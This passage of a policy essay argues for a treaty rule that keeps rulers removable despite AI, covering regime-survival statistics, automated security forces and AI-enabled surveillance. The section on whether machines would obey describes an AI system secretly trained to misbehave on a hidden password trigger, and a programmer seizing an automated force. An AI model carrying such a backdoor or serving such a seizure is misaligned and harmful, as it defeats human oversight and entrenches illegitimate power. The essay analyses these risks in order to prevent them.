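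| Annual removal rate | Chance of lasting 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (about the rate for military regimes) | 25% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 5% (about the rate for all autocracies) | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2% (about the rate for monarchies) | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If regimes have a 5 percent chance of losing power each year, about 0.6 percent of them last a century. At 0.1 percent, about 90 percent do. The formula doesn't show where between these rates rulers become irremovable, so any legal threshold is a choice. A threshold above 2 percent would forbid ordinary monarchies, which lasted well without AI, though the 2 percent figure rests on only 19 historical cases. At 0.1 percent, a ruling group would probably outlive almost everyone alive when it took power, which is close to what people mean by permanent rule.

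Defining removability also requires choosing a period within which removal must be possible. On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky includes "who is in power" among the things that could become locked in, perhaps for billions of years. But he counts a society as dynamic if such things change over decades, centuries or even millennia, so a society under a 500-year dictatorship could still qualify. A rule that aims to protect people from their rulers needs a period closer to a human lifetime.

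The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as a regime. Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes in the countries and years for which the Geddes data contain 280 autocracies and 207 periods of democracy, mainly because they count smaller changes to the rules as the end of a regime. A treaty with a numerical threshold would therefore also have to specify how to count. The rate also varies a great deal over time. In Djuve and colleagues' data, which go back to 1789, about 20 percent of regimes broke down in 1848, a year of revolutions across Europe, but only 1 to 5 percent did in any given year between 1880 and the First World War.

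The formula does not account for a ruler who is entrenching himself, whose removal rate falls over time. Suppose a regime's removal rate starts at an ordinary 5 percent and falls each year by a twentieth of its current value. The regime then has about a 36 percent chance of never losing power, because the yearly risks shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total even over endless time. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" describes the same process in words. The rate would take about 76 years to fall below 0.1 percent, by which time nearly all the danger to the regime would have passed. An enforcer that waited for the rate to cross that threshold would act far too late, which is a strong reason to ban the mechanisms that lower the rate.

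### Ability or probability

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes existential catastrophe as becoming locked into a bad set of futures, including one in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. He treats something as locked in when it is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues instead define lock-in by probability, so that a feature of the world becomes locked in when people had good reason to be uncertain about its long-run fate before some moment and have much less reason afterwards. They use the probability that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours.

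A prohibition based only on a low probability of removal would wrongly apply to popular governments. If voters were free to dismiss a party but kept choosing it for a century, its annual removal rate might be as low as an entrenched tyrant's.

Ord's definition avoids this, and the objections that Finnveden and colleagues and MacAskill raise against it matter less for a rule about rulers. A treaty can specify that people inside the country must be able to make the change against the ruler's wishes, so whether the ruler could choose to make it doesn't matter. The remaining weakness is that "almost impossible" has no clear meaning without a probability.

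Separating attempts from successes combines the advantages of both. Let *a* be the chance that somebody makes a serious attempt at removal in a given year, and *s* the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Ignoring the possibility of several attempts in one year,

*h* = *a* × *s*.

In a well-liked democratic government, the rate of removal attempts, *a*, is low because few people want a change, but the chance that an attempt succeeds, *s*, is high because an election would be enough. For a tyrant with a fully automated army, *s* is close to zero however often people try. If serious attempts come once in ten years, the annual removal rate is 5 percent when half of them succeed and 0.1 percent when one in a hundred does. A definition based on probability therefore suits a prohibition better than "almost impossible" does, provided it refers to *s*.

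This version would miss a ruler who prevented attempts by shaping what people want. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that a dictator with advanced AI is more likely to rule a population designed to endorse him than one that secretly hates him. Such a ruler would not need to watch or coerce anyone, because nobody would try to remove him, even if an attempt would have succeeded. A threshold for *h* would catch this ruler, but also a government that was popular on its merits. A separate ban on designing citizens to be loyal would be more precise than stretching the removability rule to cover this case.

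### Mexico and North Korea

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its predecessors governed Mexico for most of the twentieth century. Geddes and colleagues treat the country as having one autocratic regime from 1915 to 2000, although the party dates only from 1929. In its mature form, the regime gave each president a single six-year term. Manuel Ávila Camacho, a general, handed over to Miguel Alemán, a civilian lawyer and party loyalist he had picked. Mexico kept changing its ruler this way without changing its ruling group. Because the presidents left when their terms ended, their departures are little evidence of whether anyone could have forced them or their party out.

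Mexico under the PRI satisfies the removability rule. It would have satisfied it even in 1980, when an observer could easily have concluded that nobody would ever defeat the party at the polls. An opposition party with an organised following did so in 2000. A regime with a constant 2 percent chance of being removed each year has about an 18 percent chance of lasting 85 years, and one with a 1 percent chance each year has about a 43 percent chance. Among a few hundred such regimes, some will last that long even though people could remove all of them.

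North Korea is more troubling because its regime has held power since 1948 without advanced AI, and nobody has removed any of its rulers. Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il both died in office, and a son succeeded each of them. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives North Korea as a possible real example of a lasting dystopia that a few people enforce on the rest.

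North Korea's long survival is some evidence that its removal rate is low. If half of all new regimes had a removal rate of 2 percent a year and half had a rate of 13 percent, nearly all the survivors after 78 years would come from the 2 percent group. But survival is much weaker evidence of whether the rate is low or almost zero. A regime with a rate of 4 percent would still have about a 4 percent chance of lasting 78 years, so the record only makes rates above this unlikely. It can't show whether the Kims' rule would probably end within a few decades or could last a thousand years.

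A rule that set a threshold for *h* might therefore require an enforcer to confront a nuclear-armed state based on a guess. A rule about mechanisms gives a clearer answer. Kim Jong Un's guards, soldiers and secret police are still people, and enough of them acting together could overthrow him. North Korea therefore complies for now, but it would violate the rule if it replaced those people with machines that never refused an order. Many readers will find it hard to accept a rule that tolerates one of the world's cruellest governments, but a rule that forbade cruelty would need a different justification and far more enforcement.

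### The wording

The rule should cover ruling groups as well as rulers, and it should ignore rescue from abroad. It should also prohibit mechanisms before they have had time to lower the removal rate. A figure of one in a hundred for the chance of success is as much a choice as any other, but it has a clear meaning: with one serious attempt every ten years, rulers below it would have about a 90 percent chance or better of lasting a century. The most defensible wording is then:

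> A country may have any regime, as long as people inside it could still remove the ruler, and any closed group that supplies rulers, against their will and without greater sacrifice than people have made in past removals. Nobody may build or keep a mechanism that would leave even a large, determined attempt at removal with less than a 1% chance of success.

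## Automated security forces

Automated security forces do the work of police, guards or soldiers without depending on people who could refuse to use force. They are the most direct mechanism of entrenchment that the removability rule would forbid, because most dictators who were forced out lost power after some of their supporters turned against them or stood aside.

### Why rulers have needed other people

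In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked how a few people manage to govern so many. He reasoned that the governed always have more physical force than their governors, so every government must rest on what people believe. He thought this held even for military despots. A Roman emperor could drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his Praetorian Guard "like men, by their opinion".

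Guards may obey out of fear or for money, but Hume thought these motives were secondary. A tyrant's own strength reaches only the people near him, so nobody would fear him unless they expected others to carry out his orders. Those others may hate him too, but he can survive as long as each of them believes that the rest will obey. Once they stop believing it, his regime can collapse within days. Automated forces don't depend on this belief, because the machines fire on command whether or not anyone expects others to obey.

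In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) used the same dependence on soldiers and police to explain why revolutions still succeeded in an age of tanks. She argued that governments have always been so much better armed than their citizens that improvements in weapons hardly change the odds. But this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey orders. Once they stop, the weapons may change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian revolution. Arendt concluded that no government had ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needed secret police and informers, and slave owners needed one another's support. She allowed that robot soldiers might be an exception, by letting "one man with a push button" destroy anyone he pleased.

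Romania in 1989 fits her account well. The political scientist Milan Svolik describes in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* how riots broke out in Timișoara after nearly a decade of severe shortages. The dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, called a rally in Bucharest to condemn the riots, but the crowd of about 100,000 demanded that he resign. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. The army used force against the population until protests spread across the country, then refused to continue, although it still had the same weapons. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and after a summary military trial a firing squad shot him and his wife.

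Soldiers don't always refuse, and a few refusals may achieve nothing. In Beijing in the same year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators around Tiananmen Square, but his superiors replaced him and the army cleared the square. Roger Berkowitz observed in an essay for the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) that the governments of Bahrain and Syria had survived the Arab Spring by using violence without restraint. Syrian president Bashar al-Assad's dependence on human soldiers eventually brought him down, but only after more than a decade of civil war. In December 2024, much of his army stopped resisting a rebel advance, and he fled to Russia.

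*Why Civil Resistance Works*, by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, examined 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones, and defections by the security forces greatly improved a nonviolent campaign's chances. Part of that link may exist because soldiers also abandon governments that are already losing. Chenoweth's 2020 update in the *Journal of Democracy* found that since 2010 only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, and fewer than a tenth of violent ones. Rulers were therefore getting better at surviving revolts while they still depended on human police and soldiers.

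### How dictators have lost power

Insiders have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have. Svolik collected data on every authoritarian leader who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. His data exclude natural deaths and departures that followed a constitutional procedure, such as an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of these leaders lost power. Insiders removed 205 of them, or about 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

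Svolik uses "coup" more broadly than usual, applying it to all 205 removals by insiders, meaning anyone in the dictator's inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus. The term therefore covers both the overthrow of Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah by officers in 1966 and the vote by party colleagues that removed Khrushchev in 1964. Very new leaders are probably easier to topple, but coups are still the most common form of removal even among leaders who lasted at least a year.

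These figures are for individual leaders. Coups account for a smaller share of regime endings, about 35 percent in the data of Geddes and colleagues.

Svolik's categories also understate how much rulers depend on their supporters. He treats Ceaușescu's fall as a popular uprising, yet the army's refusal decided it. Some of the 30 leaders who stepped down under public pressure may have done so because they doubted that their troops would fire. The 205 insider removals are therefore a minimum count of rulers who fell because their supporters failed them.

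### What automation would prevent

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that machines could protect a state from rebellion, but whether their loyalty would be enough depends on what the state's human supporters would otherwise do. If the army or security forces would launch a rebellion, or fail to stop one when they could, replacing them with loyal machines would prevent it. If rebels could win even when the state's supporters resisted throughout, the regime would also have to be much stronger than its population. By this distinction, the uprising that overthrew Ceaușescu depended on disloyalty, so automating an army would prevent many uprisings as well as coups, even if the regime became no stronger relative to its population.

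Finnveden and colleagues assume that, for a regime to be safe from all rebels, machines must generate the energy and make the goods as well as police the population. People then couldn't hurt the regime by stopping work. Opponents would instead have to take some harmful action, which the regime could watch for.

A government that had automated only its police and army would still need people to run its power stations and ports. Strikes by oil workers helped to bring down the Shah of Iran in 1979. The government could use its machines to threaten strikers, and regimes have extracted a great deal of work through threats, but it is hard to force skilled people to do a job well. A country with automated security forces and a human workforce might therefore still be able to remove its ruler. Nobody has tried a general strike against such forces, so its chance of success is unknown.

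Rebels might also acquire their own machines. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of how automation could affect democracy, cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to non-state groups within two decades. This could narrow the military gap between governments and rebels, though terrorists would obtain the same weapons. The evidence from ordinary firearms is discouraging, since von Knebel reports little correlation across countries between an armed population and democracy. Libya had about 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but its rebels still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi.

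Some defenders of armed citizenries reply that citizens don't have to be able to win, because a ruler may give way if he would lose enough by suppressing them. Automation weakens this reply because a ruler who sends machines against a crowd mainly risks money, while one who sends conscripts risks their lives and their loyalty, and their families may turn against him.

Military automation could also change politics long before any revolt. As von Knebel describes, European rulers extended the vote partly to persuade large numbers of men to fight, and most laws granting universal suffrage came around major wars. A government that needs few soldiers has one less reason to share power. Fewer regimes may therefore choose to make their rulers easier to remove, though this alone doesn't make rulers irremovable.

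### A rough estimate

Svolik's figures give a rough idea of how much difference automation could make. Suppose a dictator has a 6 percent chance of being forced out each year, slightly above the rate for monarchs in the previous section. If that risk divides in the same proportions as Svolik's 303 cases, about 4.1 percentage points come from insiders, 1.2 from uprisings and public pressure, 0.4 from assassins and 0.3 from foreign intervention. At a constant annual rate *h*, the median time before removal is

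ln 2 / −ln(1 − *h*).

| Removal paths closed | Remaining annual rate | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 11 years |
| Uprisings and public pressure | 4.8% | 14 years |
| Insiders | 1.9% | 35 years |
| Insiders, uprisings and public pressure | 0.7% | 97 years |
| All except assassination | 0.4% | 175 years |

Protection from the public alone adds only about three years to the median, while protection from insiders alone triples it. Protection from both raises the median from about 11 years to about 97, and the chance of lasting half a century from under 5 percent to about 70 percent.

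The calculation makes the strong assumptions that the rates are constant and the paths independent, and it leaves out natural deaths and legal departures, so it doesn't predict that anyone will rule for 97 years. Officers who can't stage a coup might try assassination or invite a foreign army in, which would raise the remaining rates. Automated guards could also lower them, because assassins can come from a ruler's own forces. The leader of the team that killed Sadat was a lieutenant in the Egyptian army who was taking part in the parade Sadat was watching.

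Svolik's proportions also average over dictators in different positions. He distinguishes rulers whose allies can still threaten them from "established autocrats", who have accumulated so much power that their allies no longer can. Among established autocrats, Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign army, Gaddafi fell to an uprising, and Stalin died of a stroke. Automation would do less to protect such rulers from insiders, because they had already removed most of that threat.

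The result is similar for whole regimes. If automation had prevented every coup, uprising and rebel victory that Geddes and colleagues recorded, election defeats of incumbents would still have ended about 0.6 percent of regimes each year. At that rate, median survival would be about 113 years. It may be even longer, because an autocrat who lost an election could more easily refuse to leave if his forces never refused an order.

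### How many people must be able to refuse

The removability rule, as people would naturally state it, forbids *fully* automated forces. To see what the word adds, suppose a ruler needs every one of *N* human units to carry out an order, and each refuses independently with a probability of 5 percent. The chance that they all comply is

0.95^*N*.

The chance that no unit refuses is about 0.6 percent with 100 human units, 77 percent with five, and 100 percent with none. A ban that applied only when no humans remained would let a ruler cut 100 human units to five, which removes most of the protection in this example.

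Rulers can usually manage without a few of their units, as Xu's refusal in Beijing showed. If a ruler needs only 90 of his 100 units, independent refusals will stop him about 1 percent of the time. Independent refusals alone would rarely bring down a ruler with a large army.

Large armies fail their rulers because refusals are correlated. Soldiers watch one another and the crowd, and each finds it safer to disobey when others do. In the extreme case, all the units obey together 95 percent of the time and refuse together the other 5 percent, whether the ruler has 100 units or five. That 5 percent is above the 1 percent chance of success that the rule's wording requires, so even a handful of people could keep a ruler removable if he needed all of them and they had not become unusually loyal. But a ruler who chooses only five people can choose his brothers, and it is much harder to find 100,000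 soldiers who are all that loyal.

Machines running copies of one AI model would probably behave even more alike than soldiers do, because every copy tends to respond to the same input in the same way. An order given to ten thousand such machines may therefore be no more likely to meet a refusal than an order given to one.

The officers whom automation would replace are best placed to stop it, but Svolik's theory explains why they might not. He argues that only the allies' threat to overthrow a dictator deters him from taking more power at their expense. When they are unsure whether a rebellion would succeed, they may tolerate a small power grab, and several of these can leave them too weak to resist. Buying a few hundred police drones would be a small step of this kind, and a general who objected to the purchase would be risking his life.

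### Whether the machines would obey

Automation protects a ruler only if the machines stay loyal. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI systems could eventually be more reliable than people. A ruler can't know whether a regiment will fire on a crowd until he gives the order. With an AI system, engineers could test a copy in thousands of simulated uprisings beforehand, keep it from telling whether any given uprising was real, and inspect its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. But a system might misbehave only on an input that its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Somebody who had secretly trained it to respond to those factors could use them as a password.

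Nobody could provide this reliability in 2023, when Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI systems than about predicting and controlling humans. National uprisings are also rare and unlike most of what an AI system would encounter in training, so a ruler would have good reason to be unsure how an AI-controlled army would behave in one.

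Unreliable machines would protect the public much less than reluctant soldiers do. Soldiers become more likely to refuse to fire on a crowd as it grows and as they recognise people in it. A machine's errors may not follow that pattern, and a machine that disobeys an order to hold fire is more dangerous than one that obeys. An alternative to a ban is to train security robots to refuse unlawful orders, but that training might fail in a crisis, just as training for obedience might.

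Armies also still need people for much of their work. Von Knebel expects drones to reduce governments' reliance on soldiers but thinks they are unlikely to replace soldiers entirely in the near term. But armed drones might be enough for a ruler to break up a demonstration. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. According to its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), such weapons are already in use and spreading fast.

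Predictions about automated forces have a poor record. In *Reflections on Violence*, an earlier version of her argument, Arendt (1969) repeated a forecast that robot soldiers would replace human ones "within a very few years". More than half a century later, armies still consist mostly of people. But the case for acting early doesn't depend on when machine armies arrive, because a ruler who already had a loyal one could use it to resist a ban.

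Berkowitz points out that people must build, program and maintain automated security forces, so no tyrant is wholly independent. He doubts that this would restrain a tyrant much, because an electrician or programmer can more easily justify doing an ordinary job than a soldier can justify killing a protester. Their refusal would also take effect more slowly than a soldier's, since a drone may fly for weeks after its mechanic walks out. A programmer with secret access could do much more, including seizing the whole force, but such a coup might replace one entrenched ruler with another.

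### Existing limits on autonomous weapons

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Many countries support some kind of control, and 163 voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented its review conference, which ended on 21 November, from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Under the compromise described in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards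 whether it should be binding.

Even a binding treaty might do little about domestic policing. The governments in Geneva argued over whether the existing laws of war adequately cover autonomous weapons. The convention applies to armed conflicts, including civil wars, but its scope clause excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government could therefore comply with a new protocol and still use autonomous weapons against demonstrators. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar gap, since it bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it at home.

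Some of the proposed bans on autonomous weapons would be useful if governments extended them to policing. The UN and the ICRC want to ban weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and weapons that deliberately target people, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). An automated police force without anti-personnel weapons would be much less dangerous to a crowd. Amodei's proposal to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons addresses policing directly, but it is meant for democracies and so far exists only in an essay.

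More broadly, the ICRC demands "meaningful human control" over the use of force. This would make it easier to hold somebody responsible for an unlawful killing, but it wouldn't keep rulers removable, because Arendt's man with a push button has complete human control over his robots. The removability rule requires, more specifically, that force depend on people who might refuse the ruler's orders.

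A company that supplies AI can also refuse certain uses of it, as Anthropic did in 2026. It was willing to let the US military use Claude in war, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without a human decision. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) reports that a $200 million contract collapsed and the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk.

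Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, describes the supply chain risk designation as retaliation for constitutionally protected speech. A separate, narrower case was still pending in a federal appeals court in Washington at the end of August.

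The ruling protects a supplier's right to refuse, but the military remains free to drop Claude and choose another provider (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Refusal by companies is therefore much weaker than refusal by soldiers, because a ruler needs thousands of soldiers to comply but may need only one AI company. If each of five companies independently had an even chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3 percent of the time. A company's refusal also matters most before delivery, since a government with its own copy of a model may no longer need the company's consent.

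### Drafting the ban

A ban on automated forces has to specify how much force may be automatic. It is better to base the limit on what the machines could do after people refused to help than on the proportion of machines in an army. A proportion would be easy to state but nearly meaningless, because one drone squadron might defeat ten thousand police officers. If a force could almost certainly put down a national uprising or a mutiny by the human troops even after half its operators walked out, the ruler no longer depends on his operators enough for their refusal to matter.

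The ban must also specify what kind of refusal counts. An operator who can only decline to press a button has no influence if the system passes the task to someone else. The machines should therefore stop unless their operators keep renewing their consent, so that operators can disable them by staying home. Operators must also know what the machines are doing, since they can't knowingly refuse to take part in a massacre if their screens show it as a maintenance request. Finally, the operators must not all belong to a closed ruling group. In South Africa before 1994, an automated police force with only white operators could have kept white rule in place even if every operator had been free to refuse.

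These requirements might read as follows:

> No government may keep machines that could defeat a national uprising, or a revolt by its own troops, even if half of the machines' operators refused to take part. Machines that can use force at home must stop unless their operators regularly renew their consent. The operators must be numerous, include people from outside any closed ruling group, and know what the machines are doing. The ruler must have no way to bypass them and no way to replace them within a month.

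The figures of one half and one month are judgment calls. Ceaușescu fell within days of the army's refusal, so a month would give a refusal time to spread before the ruler could train new operators. "Many" should mean thousands in a large country, because a ruler could fill a few dozen posts with relatives. This text would allow ordinary police robots, bomb-disposal machines and unarmed drones that search for missing hikers.

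Countries with dangerous neighbours would object most strongly to the ban. An automated army built to repel an invasion may need to act faster than thousands of operators can consent, but a ruler could use the same machines against the country's own population. A government could propose software that required consent only within its borders. That would work only if the ruler couldn't change the software alone, so several institutions, including some outside his control, would have to approve every update. A country that refused this condition would have to accept a slower army or break the ban.

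The ban would also apply to a democracy whose machines obeyed whichever government the voters chose. Its rulers would be removable as long as this continued. But a president who controlled the machines' instructions could quickly change that, and by then no human force could stop him. Under the ban, citizens of a well-run democracy would lose some safety and convenience, and some police officers might die, to prevent an abuse of power that might never have happened.

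## Total surveillance and other barriers to removal

Human soldiers make entrenchment harder because they might refuse to fire on a crowd. But a ruler with good enough surveillance may never have to give that order, because a small loyal unit is enough to arrest the organisers before a crowd forms. The removability rule therefore also forbids total surveillance, which is monitoring so complete that the ruler can identify opponents before they can organise.

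### How surveillance prevents an attempt

People who want to remove a ruler have to find each other and act together. An officer planning a coup must sound out colleagues, any of whom might report him. A citizen who would march with 100,000 others may stay at home if he expects only a hundred. Surveillance makes it riskier to approach anyone, and when people keep quiet, they can't tell how many others agree with them.

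Suppose a plot has *n* members, the ruler has a probability *q* of detecting each one independently, and detecting one exposes the rest. The chance that the plot stays secret is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

A plot with ten members has about a 60 percent chance of staying secret if each member runs a 5 percent risk of detection. The chance falls to 1 percent, the threshold in the rule's wording, if each runs a 37 percent risk. With a hundred members, a risk of 4.5 percent each is enough to lower it to 1 percent. Surveillance can therefore miss most individual plotters and still stop nearly every large plot. This calculation is too pessimistic for movements that work in separate cells, where one arrest exposes only a few people, and it doesn't apply to a crowd already in the street, because the crowd is acting openly.

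Prevention also costs a ruler less than crushing open resistance and gives him more control, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024).

Digital technology also helps the opposition, as the use of social media in the Arab Spring showed. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) includes both effects in a game-theoretic model. A government chooses how much effort to put into preventing opposition, an opposition group chooses how much to put into organising, and new technology makes both easier. The government gains more from repression when the opposition organises more, so it represses more. Greater repression makes organising less likely to succeed, so the opposition does less of it. In the model, new technology therefore raises the level of repression and makes the government more likely to stop its opponents before they mobilise. Dragu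 and Lupu add that massacres may become rarer as a result, because there are fewer protests to suppress. An enforcer that looked only for visible violence could wrongly conclude that repression had eased.

Fear of surveillance can silence people before anyone is arrested. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people who weigh their wish to dissent against the risk of punishment. In the model, whether people speak out under perfect surveillance depends on how bold they are, not on how strongly they disagree. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* reports an experiment in Kazakhstan in which a reminder of surveillance made people 3.3 percentage points more likely to decline to answer politically sensitive questions. Telling people their answers were encrypted did not make them more willing to respond. The 3.3-point effect is small, but it came from a single reminder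 in a survey.

Surveillance can also create opponents. Krakowski (2022), in *State Surveillance Can Strengthen Opposition to Authoritarian Regimes*, argues that it can drive people to protest, and Zhan and Chen (2025) conclude from research in China that overly intrusive technology may backfire. A ruler may provoke less resentment by replacing informers with software. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, ran an experiment with students in two regions of China and found that digital surveillance damaged trust between people less than in-person surveillance did. Xu argues that this is because no human being intrudes on their private lives.

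### Watching insiders

Insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators in Svolik's data, so a ruler may gain more from watching a few hundred officers and officials than from watching millions of citizens. Researchers have mostly studied surveillance of citizens, as Yoo and Moon (2025) point out in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*.

Rulers have long tried to watch their own armies. *Don’t turn around, der Kommissar’s in town* (2022) describes political officers, loyalists whom a regime places in military units to look for signs of disloyalty. According to *La surveillance, un instrument d'évitement de l'intrusion militaire* (2025), the army in Cameroon has not taken power mainly because of surveillance of soldiers and of politicians who might give them a pretext to intervene. One country is weak evidence, and surveillance there didn't stop members of the presidential guard from trying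 to overthrow Paul Biya in 1984.

Human watchers can join a plot against the ruler they serve. In 1964 the head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny, helped his colleagues remove Khrushchev. An AI system that read every official's messages and reported only to Khrushchev might have kept him in power. It would also have needed far fewer people than human surveillance. East Germany had roughly one spy for every 66 citizens (cited in Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, 2020), and most dictatorships could never build an organisation of that size.

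China already uses technology to monitor its grid workers, the lowest-ranking agents in its surveillance system, who each watch a set of households and try to settle disputes before they grow. Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* describes a 10-point penalty system in which such agents lose one point for neglecting their patrol records and two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action. The sociologist Han Zhang used 51,611 government procurement contracts to study cities that also track these workers by GPS and make them upload live photographs from their patrols. According to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), protests fell in those cities, and this monitoring could reduce protest even without digital surveillance of the public.

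Tracking grid workers removes a quiet form of refusal, even though they are not going to stage a coup. A policeman who would never openly disobey may still skip a patrol or leave a name out of a report. The same technology could undermine the ban on automated forces, which relies on operators who can withhold their consent. They are unlikely to do so if the ruler can tell which of them are considering it.

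### Fewer protests, but not clearly longer rule

The most careful evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from China between 2014 and 2020. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 episodes of local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition AI. Police buy more of this AI after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. They therefore looked at weather conditions that make unrest more likely, and tested whether those conditions led to less unrest in prefectures (the administrative level below provinces) whose police already had more of the AI.

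One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of the weather on protests by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size. Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, which leaves fewer people who could refuse an order. They don't argue that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

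*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, prepared for a conference in August 2026, reached similar results with different data. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, but camera density alone had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city. Cameras reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. A likely explanation is that cameras discourage people only from protesting in front of them, while facial recognition lets the police find organisers at home.

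Other studies suggest that people adapt to surveillance. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) compared national surveys taken around two Chinese pilot projects and found that surveillance made people more compliant, but that the effect faded as they got used to it. Protesters in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia have responded by hiding their identities and splitting into smaller groups, according to oiip's *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* argues more generally that AI's political effects depend on the strength of a country's institutions and civil society.

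Studies that compare Chinese cities can't show whether surveillance prolongs a regime, because the same party has ruled every city throughout. Frantz and colleagues tested this across countries by scoring dictatorships from 2000 to 2017 on digital repression, which covered internet censorship, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring. When a dictatorship's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing a protest in a given year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 percent.

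The results for survival were much weaker. Regimes that scored one unit higher than others on digital repression were 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse each year, compared with an average risk of 3.7 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant under some other methods. When a regime increased its own digital repression, its risk of collapse didn't measurably change. Even if repression caused the entire 1.3-point difference, median survival would rise only from about 18 years to about 29.

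But this is weak reassurance, because the sample contained only 41 collapses, ended before the recent advances in AI, and included almost no data on the surveillance of officers and officials. It also covers a period in which the public had become more dangerous to dictators. Protests brought down 23 percent of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, up from 16 percent before 2001, while the share brought down by coups dropped from about a third to 9 percent. The African coups since 2020 may have shifted the balance back toward coups.

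The communist regimes in East Germany and Romania fell in 1989 despite surveillance by their secret police. Both had kept control of their secret police after Stalin's death and expanded them to suppress dissent, as the political scientist Henry Thomson describes in a book on eight communist regimes. The secret police probably knew the names of many protesters, but the regimes still needed people willing to act against a very large crowd.

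### When surveillance becomes total

Police also use most of these tools to catch burglars and find missing children. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that digital surveillance is spreading in the United States and Western Europe as well as in dictatorships, and that vague standards of suspicion can let authorities use it against peaceful protesters or whole ethnic minorities. A ban on cameras or facial recognition would hamper much ordinary policing, and few governments would accept it. Evidence from China also suggests that such a ban would target the wrong thing, because cameras did little until police combined them with software that could identify people.

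Surveillance becomes total when a ruler can identify people almost anywhere, link the records of whom they meet and talk to, and search those records without already suspecting anyone. Opponents then have nowhere to make contact undetected. A ban can prohibit this capability without naming particular devices.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already does this. Since February 2025 it has generally prohibited police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Member states may allow exceptions to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in certain serious crimes. Police normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start first and apply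 within 24 hours. The act also bans AI systems that build facial-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.

The act is a useful precedent because it defines a capability by what it does, where and how fast, and allows ordinary police work to continue. But it would not keep a ruler removable. It excludes systems used solely for national security, which a government would probably cite as its reason for watching its opponents. It allows police to search recorded footage under looser conditions, and a ruler who wants to arrest organisers can usually wait until the next morning. It also doesn't cover a ruler tapping officers' phones.

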